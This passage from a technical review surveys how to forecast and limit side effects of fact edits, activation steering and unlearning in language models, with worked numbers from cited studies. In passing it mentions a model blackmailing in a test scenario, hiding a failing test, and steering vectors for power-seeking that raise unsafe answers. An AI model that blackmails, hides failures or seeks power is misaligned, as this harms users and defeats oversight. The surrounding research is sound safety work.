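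The tests of both scores covered three models and five editing methods, with 1,000 pairs of facts per model. One fact in each pair was edited, and each score was compared with how much the model's output on the other fact changed. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.92 for the cosine of activations, and between 0.31 and 0.69 for GradSim. On Llama 3 8B, the newest of the three models, the correlation for GradSim never exceeded 0.47.

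These figures are probably higher than an editor would see in practice. The team chose pairs that covered a wide range of observed changes, which are easier to rank than random pairs, where most facts barely change. Because the vector comes from the name, the score also can't distinguish between facts about the same subject. For two prompts that begin with "Michael Jordan", the cosine is 1 whether the second is about his team or his mother. Because the team measured only the size of each change, a high score may reflect either a change the edit requires or damage.

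### Forecasting the effects of a steering vector

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* covers 67 behaviours, ranging from asking for clarification to refusing risky requests, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had working steering vectors for about 50 of these behaviours in each model. They applied each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, and another language model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

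Between 33 and 50 per cent of the possible side effects were statistically significant. The median significant effect moved a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths, compared with about 0.007 points for random vectors.

Two behaviours often affected each other differently. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. In 18 to 26 per cent of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs like this. The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't predict such cases. A vector's cosine with the refusal vector also didn't correlate positively with its effect on refusals, so a low cosine with refusal is no evidence that a vector is safe.

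The study's own forecast treats the steered behaviour i and the affected behaviour j differently:

forecast(i → j) = (W v_i) · r_j

Here v_i is the steering vector, and the matrix W estimates what a change at the steered layer becomes four or five layers later. The vector r_j is a probe, a linear formula that estimates the score for behaviour j from the activation at that later layer. The researchers fitted W and the probes on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model.

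A two-dimensional example with invented numbers shows how this can give opposite signs. Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged.

| Behaviour | Steering vector | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Admitting uncertainty | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Steering towards thoroughness raises the uncertainty score by 0.6, while steering towards uncertainty lowers the thoroughness score by 0.6. The cosine between the two steering vectors is zero, which would suggest that neither affects the other's score.

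The researchers tested the forecast on steering vectors whose effects they had not used to make it, holding out each behaviour in turn. The rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.35, 0.39 and 0.35 in the three models. Using the cosine between steering vectors instead gave 0.15, 0.14 and 0.28. Noise in the measurements would limit even a perfect forecast to between 0.83 and 0.91. These results exclude behaviours that the probes could not reliably detect. With all 67 behaviours included, the forecast's correlations fell to between 0.22 and 0.30.

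Most of the error seems to come from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and applied the same probes to the resulting activations, the correlations were 0.33, 0.45 and 0.34, hardly better than the forecast's.

### What sets the size and the sign

The size of a side effect depended more on which behaviour was affected than on which was steered. The affected behaviour explained 45, 34 and 49 per cent of the variance in size in the three models, while the steered behaviour explained 8, 15 and 5 per cent. Some behaviours, such as showing initiative or giving examples, change under many different steering vectors. One pattern, ranging from brief to elaborate answers, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variance in the measured effects.

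The sign of a side effect depended on which behaviour was steered and which was measured. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative by 1.09 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered it by 0.90. Among the tenth of effects that the forecast ranked as largest, it got the sign right 68, 78 and 71 per cent of the time in the three models. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 per cent of the time. The plain cosine, despite its symmetry, reached 66, 75 and 67 per cent on its own top tenth, and the difference from the forecast was not statistically significant in any model. The forecast has a clearer advantage in that it also covers behaviours with no working steering vector.

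The forecasting method was poor at finding the largest effects. Of the five behaviours it ranked highest for each vector, only 25 to 34 per cent were among the largest tenth of measured effects. Choosing the five behaviours that had moved most on average under *other* vectors raised this to 42 to 54 per cent. The top half of all the forecasts contained only 62 to 69 per cent of the large effects, compared with about 50 per cent for a random half.

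A developer who has steered the model before should therefore use the record of those runs to judge which behaviours are likely to change a lot, and use the forecast to estimate the direction of each change. A developer without such a record can start with the behaviours that changed most in published benchmarks, such as the social behaviours in *SteeringSafety*.

The forecast can also help researchers choose between vectors. Ranking vectors by the length of W v gave correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with their total side effects. These correlations arose partly because the researchers used different strengths for different vectors, and adjusting for strength lowered them to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56.

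Forecasting is worthwhile when there are many candidate vectors, because W and the probes can be reused, or when the tests take a lot of effort. Measuring one vector on all 67 behaviours took about 1,920 answers, roughly as many as it took to train the forecast. For a single vector and tests that take little effort, a developer may as well steer the model and measure the side effects directly.

A language model produced all the scores. A second model's scores closely matched them, but when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing those scores, agreement reached the study's threshold for only four behaviours.

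### Overlap between planes

A single direction may not capture a whole behaviour. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, represent each behaviour by two directions, which span a plane. Their main experiments cover five categories of request that models often refuse, including requests for copyrighted material and help with deception. They used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

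To measure the overlap of two planes, the team found the direction in each plane that comes closest to the other plane, then paired the remaining perpendicular directions. The overlap is the average of the squared cosines of the angles between the paired directions. For example, cosines of 0.9 and 0.3 give an overlap of (0.81 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.45. Before measuring overlap, the team removed the directions most strongly associated with the choice between refusing and complying, which had made all the categories look alike.

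They then projected out one category's plane and measured how the model's preference for refusing changed on every category. In the three smaller models, the average effect on the other categories was more than 90 per cent as large as the effect on the targeted category. The overlap predicted the size of these effects poorly, with a Pearson correlation of 0.43 in Llama-3-8B, 0.16 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.21 in Mistral-7B. The correlation was about 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while Mistral-Small-24B showed a different trend.

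Sharma and colleagues propose that the effects also depend on the angle between the steered category's plane and the directions for the refusal decision. They report the strongest effects where the overlap is high and this angle is small. Since this angle depends only on the steered category, it could explain why steering category A affects category B differently than steering B affects A. However, one of their analyses of the larger models links *larger* angles to stronger effects, so the angle's role is unsettled.

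Side effects were also likely in this experiment because all five categories end in the same choice between refusing and complying. The team found broadly similar patterns for sycophancy, but a high overlap is at most a reason to test a pair of behaviours, and pairs with low overlap are still worth testing.

### Forecasts for single words

Simple geometry works much better for words. Suppose an operator steers a model by adding a multiple of the J-lens vector v_s, which belongs to the word s. By the first-order rule, the score of another word t should change in proportion to

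v_t · v_s / |v_s|

Steering a model towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested this on 19 language models with between 410 million and 14 billion parameters. They steered each model towards 300 words in turn, at a layer about halfway through, and recorded the probabilities of 1,500 words.

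The forecast and measured shifts in the other words had a mean rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when the researchers shuffled the words. They had first subtracted the average shift for each steered word and for each affected word, so the result doesn't come from words that rise under any steering. Each push was as long as a typical residual-stream vector, far beyond the range in which a linear approximation should be accurate, but the approximation apparently still gets much of the order of the shifts right.

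The forecast covers only the probabilities of words, so it does not yet predict behavior. The word "honest", for example, can appear in a truthful report or a false one. Whether a model reports a failing test or hides it depends on a whole sequence of words and on how the model interprets its situation.

The vectors are also averages over ordinary text, while the behavior that worries developers often appears in unusual situations, where the model may respond differently. Murphy and Brostow used single-token words and base models, which have not been trained as assistants. To test behavior in the blackmail scenario, for example, researchers would have to use the vectors for "fake" and "scenario" to forecast how often the model will attempt blackmail once those vectors are ablated, and then run the ablation.

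### How far the damage from unlearning reaches

Su, Shah and Le (*PreUnlearn*, 2026) measured how damage from unlearning spreads, then tried to predict it from the texts alone. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and built ten forget sets per topic, each with 50 passages. They used three methods to unlearn each of the 100 sets separately from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

The table shows the average results for gradient ascent on Llama. The quiz asked multiple-choice questions about the passages.

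| Passages tested | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Change in quiz accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.20 times | −9.3 |
| Same topic | 3.80 times | −3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.42 times | −2.9 |

The damage fades with distance, as in *RippleBench*, but it extends to unrelated topics. Quiz performance on those topics fell nearly as much as on the rest of the forgotten topic. The other two methods did much less damage, which also faded with distance, but they removed less too, since perplexity on the forget set rose to at most 1.65 times its original value.

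To compare methods that forget different amounts, Su and colleagues divide the damage by the forgetting:

damage ratio = log(perplexity ratio on the tested passages) / log(perplexity ratio on the forget set)

A ratio of 0 means no damage to the tested passages, and a ratio of 1 means as much damage as to the forget set. The ratio computed from the averages in the table is 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics.

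The audit predicts this ratio from 80 features of the forget set, the tested passages and the relation between them, including the length and variety of the texts. It uses no gradients or activations from the model that will undergo unlearning. A separate small model represents each text's meaning as a vector, called an embedding. The strongest feature is the distance between the average embedding of the forget set and that of the tested passages, and the damage decreases as this distance grows.

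On a topic left out of the audit, the best of three regression methods explained between 58 and 89 per cent of the variance in the ratio, depending on the model and the unlearning method. But for gradient ascent on Qwen, the best regression method explained 75 per cent and the worst 26 per cent.

How well the audit *ranks* cases is less clear, because the paper's figures conflict. For the method UNDIAL on Llama, one table gives a rank correlation of 0.59, while the text gives at least 0.86 for what appears to be the same test. In that table, features based only on the average embeddings achieved 0.60 for UNDIAL. For the other two methods, they achieved 0.43 and 0.35, compared with 0.54 and 0.56 for all 80 features.

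The audit also needs data from earlier unlearning runs, and this study used 90 for each combination of model and method. A company that handles many deletion requests might accumulate that many. Others could rank topics by distance alone, which needs no earlier runs but will miss more side effects. Su and colleagues did not test RMU, and methods like it that change activations directly may spread damage differently.

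### Choosing a forecast

The forecasts differ in how much work they need beforehand and in what they predict.

| Forecast | What it needs | What it predicts | Result on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradSim | A gradient for each fact | Whether an edit carries over to a related fact | Correlation up to 0.85 where the fact should change, and none clearly where it should not |
| Cosine of activations | Part of one run for each fact | Size of the change in another fact | Rank correlation 0.70 to 0.92, on selected pairs |
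| Steering forecast | The vector and 1,300 to 2,000 scored answers | Order and sign of side effects | Rank correlation 0.35 to 0.39 for new vectors |
| Overlap of planes | Contrasting prompts for each behaviour | Size of side effects | Correlation 0.16 to 0.43 in the smaller models |
| J-lens vectors | A Jacobian averaged over many texts | Shifts in the probabilities of words | Mean rank correlation 0.70 |
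| Unlearning audit | About 90 earlier unlearning runs | Damage relative to forgetting | 58 to 89 per cent of variance, with the best regression |

The results are not directly comparable, because cases that differ widely are easier to rank than similar ones. None of the forecasts distinguishes a required consequence of an edit from an off-target effect.

### Testing the top of the list and a random sample

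Forecasts this inaccurate can't replace testing, but they can help decide what to test first. Testing only the top of the list doesn't show how much the forecast missed, but also testing a random sample of the rest provides an estimate.

Suppose a developer has a vector that reduces flattery and can test 40 other behaviours. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Some behaviours, such as refusing harmful requests, are important enough to test whatever the forecast, so the developer doesn't count those toward the 40. That leaves 100 to choose from. The developer decides in advance that a change of half a point on a four-point scale counts as large, and ranks the behaviours by how much each changed on average in earlier steering runs. The developer then tests the top 20 and 20 chosen at random from the other 80.

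| Group | Behaviours | Tested | Large changes found | Estimated large changes in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the list | 20 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Rest of the list | 80 | 20 | 2 | 80 × 2/20 = 8 |

The estimated total is 17 large changes, and the top of the list contained 9 of them, or about half. Six probably remain among the 60 untested behaviours. The estimate is rough because the sample is so small, and the 95 per cent range for the rest of the list is 2 to 23 large changes. Even if the sample had contained none, the rest of the list could have contained as many as 11.

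Testing the top 40 instead might have found a few more large changes, but the developer would have had no estimate for the other 60 behaviours. How to divide the tests depends on how accurate the forecast has been. If earlier samples rarely turned up a large change, the developer can run more of the tests on behaviours at the top of the list.

The sign forecast helps in designing the individual tests. If the forecast is that the vector will make the model less warm, the prompts should include some where warmth matters, such as a message from a grieving user.

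The same procedure works for other interventions, but the ranking differs. For a fact edit, the editor can rank facts that should stay the same by the cosine similarity between their activations and the edited fact's activations. Facts that should change need a separate list that starts with the lowest GradSim, because the edit is most likely to miss those. For unlearning, the editor ranks topics, starting with those closest to the one being unlearned.

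If the two large changes in the random sample both concern, for instance, how the model handles disagreement, the developer should test the remaining behaviours of that kind next. The developer should leave those results out of the estimate, because the extra behaviours were not chosen at random, but add them to the record used to rank behaviours for the next vector.

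## Limiting side effects while keeping the intended change

When tests reveal a side effect, the developer can try to prevent it while keeping the intended change. One option is to adjust the direction of the edit so that it doesn't affect the computations that use the representation but should stay the same. The developer can also apply the edit to fewer inputs, or penalise changes to outputs that should not change.

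### Removing one reader from the edit

Take the two readers used earlier to illustrate the first-order rule, t = (0.8, 0.6) and o = (0.6, 0.8). Adding t moves the target by 1 and the other reader by 0.96. To spare o, the developer subtracts the part of the edit that lies along it:

t − (t · o) o = (0.8, 0.6) − 0.96 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.224, −0.168)

This vector has no effect on o, but it moves the target by only 0.0784. To restore the full effect, the vector must be multiplied by about 12.8, which gives (2.86, −2.14), an edit 3.57 times as long as the original. In general, the edit must be 1 / sin θ times as long as the original, where θ is the angle between the two readers. At 60 degrees it is only 15 per cent longer, and at 5 degrees it is more than 11 times as long. If both readers use the same direction, an edit of any length that leaves o unchanged also leaves the target unchanged.

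A longer edit risks more side effects. The squared effect on a randomly oriented reader grows with the square of the edit's length, so here it becomes 12.8 times as large. More neurons cross their thresholds, and normalisation leaves less of the original stream. Any error in the estimate of o also has a larger effect. If the estimate is off by 5 degrees, the lengthened edit can still move the real o by 3.57 × sin 5°, or 0.31.

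The developer can settle for less protection:

| Effect on o | Length of the shortest edit that moves t by 1 |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.92 |
| 0 | 3.57 |

Accepting half a unit of side effect almost halves the length. That may be the better choice if o can shift slightly without changing any answer.

### Keeping weight edits away from known keys

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, apply the same idea to factual edits. ROME's rank-one edit and MEMIT both balance the new facts against the old ones. AlphaEdit is instead designed to change the weights only along directions that the keys of existing facts don't use. The team collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia as the columns of a matrix K₀. The directions perpendicular to all these keys form what the paper calls the null space of K₀, and a matrix P projects onto it. Replacing the weight change Δ with ΔP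 gives ΔP K₀ = 0, so each of these keys retrieves exactly what it did before.

For a single edit, the method's formula gives another key k this change:

change at k = (v₀ − W k₀) × (k · P k₀) / (1 + k₀ · P k₀)

The 1 comes from a penalty on the size of the edit. If k lies entirely in the directions already in use, P removes it and the change at k is zero, however similar k is to the edited key k₀. But P also removes part of k₀. If k₀ · P k₀ is 9, the edit produces 90 per cent of the intended change at k₀, and if it is 1, the edit produces half.

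After 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98.9 per cent of the edited facts, compared with 65.7 per cent with MEMIT. The score on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5 per cent before editing to 67.9 per cent, and to 51.6 per cent with MEMIT. The method therefore lost more than 20 points on the facts most at risk, despite having a proof of perfect preservation.

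The proof needs directions that the old keys don't use at all, but Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that 100,000 keys typically use every direction at least a little. AlphaEdit treats a direction as free if the keys use it less than some cutoff, so each edit leaks slightly into old knowledge. Over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B, the accumulated leak often exceeded MEMIT's.

The projection may not be what makes AlphaEdit work. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that only a few dozen directions exceed the default cutoff, so P changes almost nothing. Switching it off made little difference in most of the settings they tried, while changing the penalty on the edit's size made a large difference. When they lowered the cutoff to protect more directions, edits disturbed neighbouring facts less, but many more edits failed. The protected directions also carry information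 that the new facts need, which is the same problem as with t and o, but in thousands of dimensions.

In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) reproduced the original scores and then made further edits. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B as percentages.

| Edits | New answer preferred | Neighbouring subjects correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.8 | 89.5 |
| 2,000 | 99.3 | 69.0 |
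| 5,000 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| 10,000 | 69.4 | 52.9 |

After 5,000 edits, all four models in this test scored close to 50 per cent on the edited facts, no better than guessing. GPT-J scored 97.8 per cent again after 10,000 edits, but the researchers can't say whether that recovery is real. Llama-3-8B's score on the MMLU exam fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by the end of the test. The model's ability to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, although none of the edits concerned safety.

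The method hardly worked on Gemma-2-2B, where 2,000 edits brought the first score to only 45.3 per cent. This model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, which may break the method's assumption that the effect of a weight change is added directly to the stream. The edited models also wrote incoherent text even though their probability scores looked excellent, but a fault in the published code may be partly responsible.

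Edits that each do little harm can ruin a model together. Liu and his co-authors found that general ability collapsed once the total change to the weights had grown large. They also proved that taking the keys of earlier edits into account keeps the total smaller, provided that the edits don't pull in opposite directions. *BetaEdit* does this and restores the penalty for disturbing old keys. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes similar damage. After 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, the main directions of the edited weight matrix had rotated far from their original positions, and general ability had declined as the rotation grew.

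### Erasing a concept with the smallest possible change

AlphaEdit protects a list of old facts. A developer may instead want to remove one concept from the activations while disturbing everything else as little as possible. *LEACE* (2023) solves this problem exactly when the concept only has to be hidden from linear classifiers, which decide from a weighted sum of an activation's entries.

The method relies on a theorem that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. "Better" here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss such as the one normally used in training. The idea of the proof is that a linear classifier's average loss can't be lower than it would be if each activation were replaced by its class average. If those averages are equal, the replacement gives the classifier the same input for every class,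 so it can only make a constant guess.

Many changes would make the averages equal, and LEACE makes the one with the smallest mean squared size. For two classes whose averages differ by δ, it is

h′ = h − δ × (δ · Σ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (δ · Σ⁻¹δ)

where μ is the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. The fraction has the same form as the spill under ROME.

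Suppose δ = (1, 0), and the activation's two entries each have mean zero and variance 1, with covariance 0.5. Projecting out δ sets the first entry to zero, a mean squared change of 1. LEACE instead sets the first entry to half the second, which is its best linear prediction from the second entry. The class averages still match, and the mean squared change is 0.75. According to *MidSteer* (2026), removing a concept by ordinary steering is the special case of LEACE in which the activations have zero mean and uncorrelated entries of variance 1.

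The researchers tested LEACE on BERT, an older Google model, using short biographies labelled by gender and profession. After the edit, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier correctly identified their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

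But when they retrained the profession classifier on the erased activations, the gap rose again to 0.158. This is probably because LEACE equalises the average activations of women and men overall, but the averages for female and male nurses, for example, can still differ. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines this kind of leak and contrasts LEACE's overall guarantee with one that must hold within each group. It also describes SPLINCE, a variant that preserves the covariance between the activations and the task label, such as profession.

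The smallest change to the activations that erases a concept can still change behaviour substantially. When the researchers erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) at every layer of LLaMA 7B, its loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. Many computations evidently use this information. A cruder erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher who used it to measure the model's reliance on parts of speech would have overestimated it.

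The theorem doesn't cover nonlinear readers, and MLP neurons are nonlinear. Suppose that along some direction, 90 per cent of texts with the concept have the value 1, the other 10 per cent have −9, and all texts without the concept have 0. Both groups average zero, so LEACE leaves this direction unchanged. But a single ReLU neuron reading it is active on 90 per cent of the texts with the concept and on none of the texts without it. The LEACE paper suggests that it is probably impossible to block every nonlinear reader without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

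### Finding the part of a steering vector that weakens safety

To project out a reader, the developer first has to know its direction. Contrasting harmful and harmless requests gives a direction for refusal, but removing it from a steering vector helps only a little. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, instead search for the direction whose removal best restores safety.

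They start with an ordinary steering vector v and a random unit vector r, and compute

v* = v − (r · v) r

They then stretch v* to the length of v and adjust r by gradient descent. Keeping the original length avoids the risks of a longer edit, but it doesn't guarantee the full effect. With the readers t and o, the same method would leave 28 per cent of the effect on the target.

The objective is to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The researchers let the unsteered model begin its answer and look at a short list of tokens typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". If p(s) is the unsteered model's probability for token s and q(s) is the steered model's, the loss at each position is

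sum over refusal tokens of p(s) log(p(s) / q(s))

If steering lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.8 to 0.4, this token contributes 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, the contribution is −0.09, so the optimiser can gain by making the model refuse more than it originally did.

Two constraints keep the steered model from refusing everything. On prompts about the steered behaviour, its outputs must stay within a small KL divergence of those under the original vector. On harmless requests, refusal tokens must not become more likely than they are without steering. Each constraint has a weight that rises while the constraint is violated and falls while it is satisfied. The method is not guaranteed to find the best direction, and it meets the constraints only approximately.

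Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (accepting correction), power-seeking and self-awareness on three models. They presented harmful requests in seven ways, three of which they had not used in the optimisation. The table gives the average percentage of harmful requests that received an unsafe answer.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
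| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

In the worst combination of behaviour and attack, Llama's rate fell from 51.2 to 8.3 per cent. On average, the repaired vectors kept 105 per cent of the intended effect in the smaller Qwen model, 113 per cent in Llama and 88 per cent in the larger Qwen. False refusals of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests rose by at most 4.2 points compared with the original vector. This is good evidence that much of the harm came from an overlap the developer can remove. If refusal and the target behaviour had depended on exactly the same direction, the repair could not have preserved both.

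Both constraints were necessary. For Llama's corrigibility vector, dropping the constraint on false refusals raised false refusals by 13.2 points over the unsteered model, and dropping both constraints raised them by 50.4 points and reversed the intended effect. Removing more directions didn't help much. With the power-seeking vector in Qwen2.5-7B, removing a second direction reduced unsafe answers by a further 1.9 points but cut the intended effect by more than half.

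The repair also has to be redone for each vector, which took 90 to 120 minutes on one graphics processor. The directions learned for different behaviours were similar but not the same. Removing their average from a new vector, for sycophancy, reduced the rise in unsafe answers from 10.6 to 4.7 points, whereas removing a direction learned specifically for that vector brought the rate below the unsteered model's. The optimiser preserves only what the loss and constraints measure, so the repaired vector could still make the model harsher, for example.

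### Steering only some inputs

A developer who can't separate two readers can still limit the occasions on which the edit reaches them. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, add a second vector that acts as a switch. (They abbreviate their method to CAST, as Li and Kasneci do theirs, though the two have little in common.)

The developer collects prompts that should trigger steering and prompts that should not, and extracts a condition vector c that separates their activations. The stream then changes according to

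h′ = h + g a v

where v is the steering vector and a its strength. The switch g is 1 if the similarity between h and its projection onto c passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The team searches for the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold that best separate the training prompts. Once the switch turns on, steering continues for the rest of the answer.

They used this to make models refuse harmful requests, and tested it on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts the models refused before and after.

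| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 → 90.7 | 0.0 → 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 → 86.2 | 5.2 → 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 → 83.3 | 1.0 → 2.4 |

Adding the same refusal vector without the switch made the models refuse harmless prompts as well.

How much the remaining errors matter depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose Hermes 2 Pro receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. At the rates in the table, the switch makes it refuse 64 more of the harmful requests and about 1,400 more of the harmless ones, or about 22 for each harmful request it stops. The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro, and were much further from the threshold than a nurse's question about overdoses would be. Lee and colleagues found that their method was worse at restricting a model to one topic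 when that topic resembled the others, so it worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions.

A switch does not reduce side effects on the inputs that trigger it. If the vector makes the model colder, everyone whose request passes the threshold gets the colder model, whether or not the request should have triggered the switch.

Later methods replace the hard switch with something more gradual. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adjusts the strength to the input, which should soften mistakes near the threshold. *GAPS* (2026) decides separately for each neuron at each step. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* also discusses AlphaSteer, which learns a matrix that should turn harmless activations into a steering vector of nearly zero. This borrows AlphaEdit's null space, but for a stream of 4,096 numbers the matrix has about 17 million entries, and with few examples it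 can easily fit their accidents. (Preventative steering restricts timing in another way, by adding a vector only during training.)

### Penalising changes to other outputs

All the methods so far require some knowledge of the model's internals. A developer can also list inputs on which the outputs should stay the same, and train the model with a penalty for changing those outputs. Unlearning uses retain sets in this way, and the same approach can make steering safer.

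Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, in *Steering Without Side Effects*, first train the model so that adding the steering vector changes its outputs on harmless inputs very little, as measured by KL divergence. They then steer the model. Their best version prevented 44 per cent of the attacks that succeeded on the original Llama-2-chat-7B, while helpfulness on harmless requests stayed almost the same.

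For a factual edit, retraining on every change would be slow, so *FisherEdit* approximates the penalty in advance. For small changes Δ to the weights,

average KL divergence ≈ ½ × sum of F Δ² over all edited weights

where F is estimated as the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Changing a weight by 0.1 costs 0.02 if its F is 4, and 0.00005 if its F is 0.01. The edit can therefore use the second weight freely while largely sparing the first. In sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, this raised the score on neighbouring subjects from AlphaEdit's 73.3 to 75.7 per cent, with practically every edit still succeeding. The sum treats each weight separately, however, so it misses harm that arises only when several weights change together.

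In unlearning, a penalty can also separate the knowledge to be forgotten from the knowledge to be kept. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, add a term that keeps the activations for a text to be forgotten close to those for its paraphrase and pushes them away from those for texts to be retained. This improved the overall score of five unlearning methods in all 25 combinations of method and benchmark. In one case, a measure of entanglement fell from 92.2 to 11.1. Separating the activations before any forgetting also improved the later unlearning. This agrees with the finding by Wybitul and colleagues that entanglement causes damage. Their gradient masking has to be done during the original training, whereas the added term works on a model that is already trained.

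These penalties protect only the model's behavior on inputs like those the developer samples. *FisherEdit* estimates F from 1,000 examination questions, so its penalty does little to protect a weight that matters for refusing dangerous requests but not for the exam. Even within the sample, a low average divergence can hide a large change on a few inputs, so the developer should also check the largest changes, and keep some examples out of training for this check.

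A penalty can also preserve outputs that the edit should change. If an editor changes Michael Jordan's sport to tennis and the retained examples include a sentence about him bringing a basketball to work, training will preserve his association with basketball. A larger sample is more likely to include such examples unless someone removes them first.

| Method | What the developer must know beforehand | Remaining risk |
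|---|---|---|
| Projecting out a reader | The direction of each reader to protect | A longer edit disturbs other readers, and errors in the direction grow with it |
| AlphaEdit | A large sample of keys for existing facts | Small leaks and weight changes build up, and stronger protection makes edits fail |
| LEACE | Examples labelled with the concept | Nonlinear readers can still detect the concept, and differences can remain within groups |
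| Li and Kasneci's search | Harmful, harmless and target prompts, and the tokens that signal a refusal | Behaviours outside the loss and constraints can still change |
| Conditional steering | Examples of when to steer and when not to | Misclassified inputs, and full side effects whenever steering is on |
| Penalties on retained outputs | A representative sample of what should stay the same | Unsampled inputs, rare large changes and blocked required consequences |

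## What can be proved about side effects, and when to accept them

Every method of limiting side effects leaves some risk, so developers have to decide how much to accept. They can sometimes prove that an edit must cause at least a certain amount of damage, or that the damage can't exceed a certain size. When they can prove neither, they can still use tests to put a limit on how often the edited model is likely to fail.

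### Damage that no method can avoid

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, derived a minimum amount of damage for models that generate images from text. Suppose a developer wants such a model to stop drawing horses but to keep drawing donkeys and everything else. The result is

γ ≥ κ (1 − ε) / L

- ε is the highest probability that any prompt still makes the edited model draw a horse. This includes prompts that only hint at one, such as "a jockey at the racetrack".
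- γ is the damage to other concepts. It is the average distance by which the edit moves the activations at one chosen layer, over prompts for every concept except horses.
- κ is the overlap. The horse region consists of the activations for all prompts that produce a horse, plus everything within a fixed distance of them. κ is the share of this region's volume that also lies in the region of some other concept.
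- L connects activations to images. If an activation moves by a distance x, the probability of drawing a given concept changes by at most L times x.

The team estimates κ at 0.81 for horses and 0.27 for castles. If ε is 0.05 and L is 2 (chosen only for illustration), γ must be at least 0.38 for horses and 0.13 for castles. These values are distances between activations, so they don't measure how many donkeys the model will get wrong.

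The proof starts with a horse prompt, which produces a horse with certainty before the edit and with probability at most ε afterwards. The probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε) / L, which is 0.475 in the example. The proof then assumes that the activation of any other prompt in the horse region moves at least as far. It also assumes that at least a share κ of the prompts for other concepts have activations in that region, so the average movement is at least κ times 0.475.

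The last step doesn't follow from the definition of κ, because κ is a share of the *horse* region, while the average is over prompts for *other* concepts. Wang and colleagues state the step as an assumption and argue that it holds if prompts are spread evenly over each concept's region. But suppose the horse region has a volume of 100, of which 81 is overlap, and the other concepts together fill a volume of 6,400. Prompts spread evenly over that larger volume would land in the overlap about 1.3 per cent of the time, not 81 per cent.

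The team's own list of test concepts has the same problem. Only seven of its 64 concepts besides horses count as neighbours of horses. Even if every prompt for those seven fell in the overlap, that would be 11 per cent of the prompts, and the minimum would drop from 0.38 to 0.05. Replacing κ with the measured share of other prompts in the horse region would make the formula sound at this step.

The middle step is also open to doubt. A prompt that reliably produces a donkey never produced a horse even before the edit, so the edit doesn't have to change it. The definition of L implies that its activation is at least 1 / L (0.5 in the example) away from the activation of any prompt that always produces a horse. The team argues that nearby activations move together. That is plausible for an edit that suppresses a whole region, but the bound might not hold for an edit that treated donkey and horse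 prompts differently.

Existing methods seem to move neighbours along with the target. When tested on erasing horses, all six methods moved the activations for ponies, donkeys and deer further than those for castles and cars. TRUST, one of the six, moved the activations for horses by 15.8 on average, those for their neighbours by 8.8 and those for the unrelated concepts by 3.1.

### Thirteen ways to erase a concept

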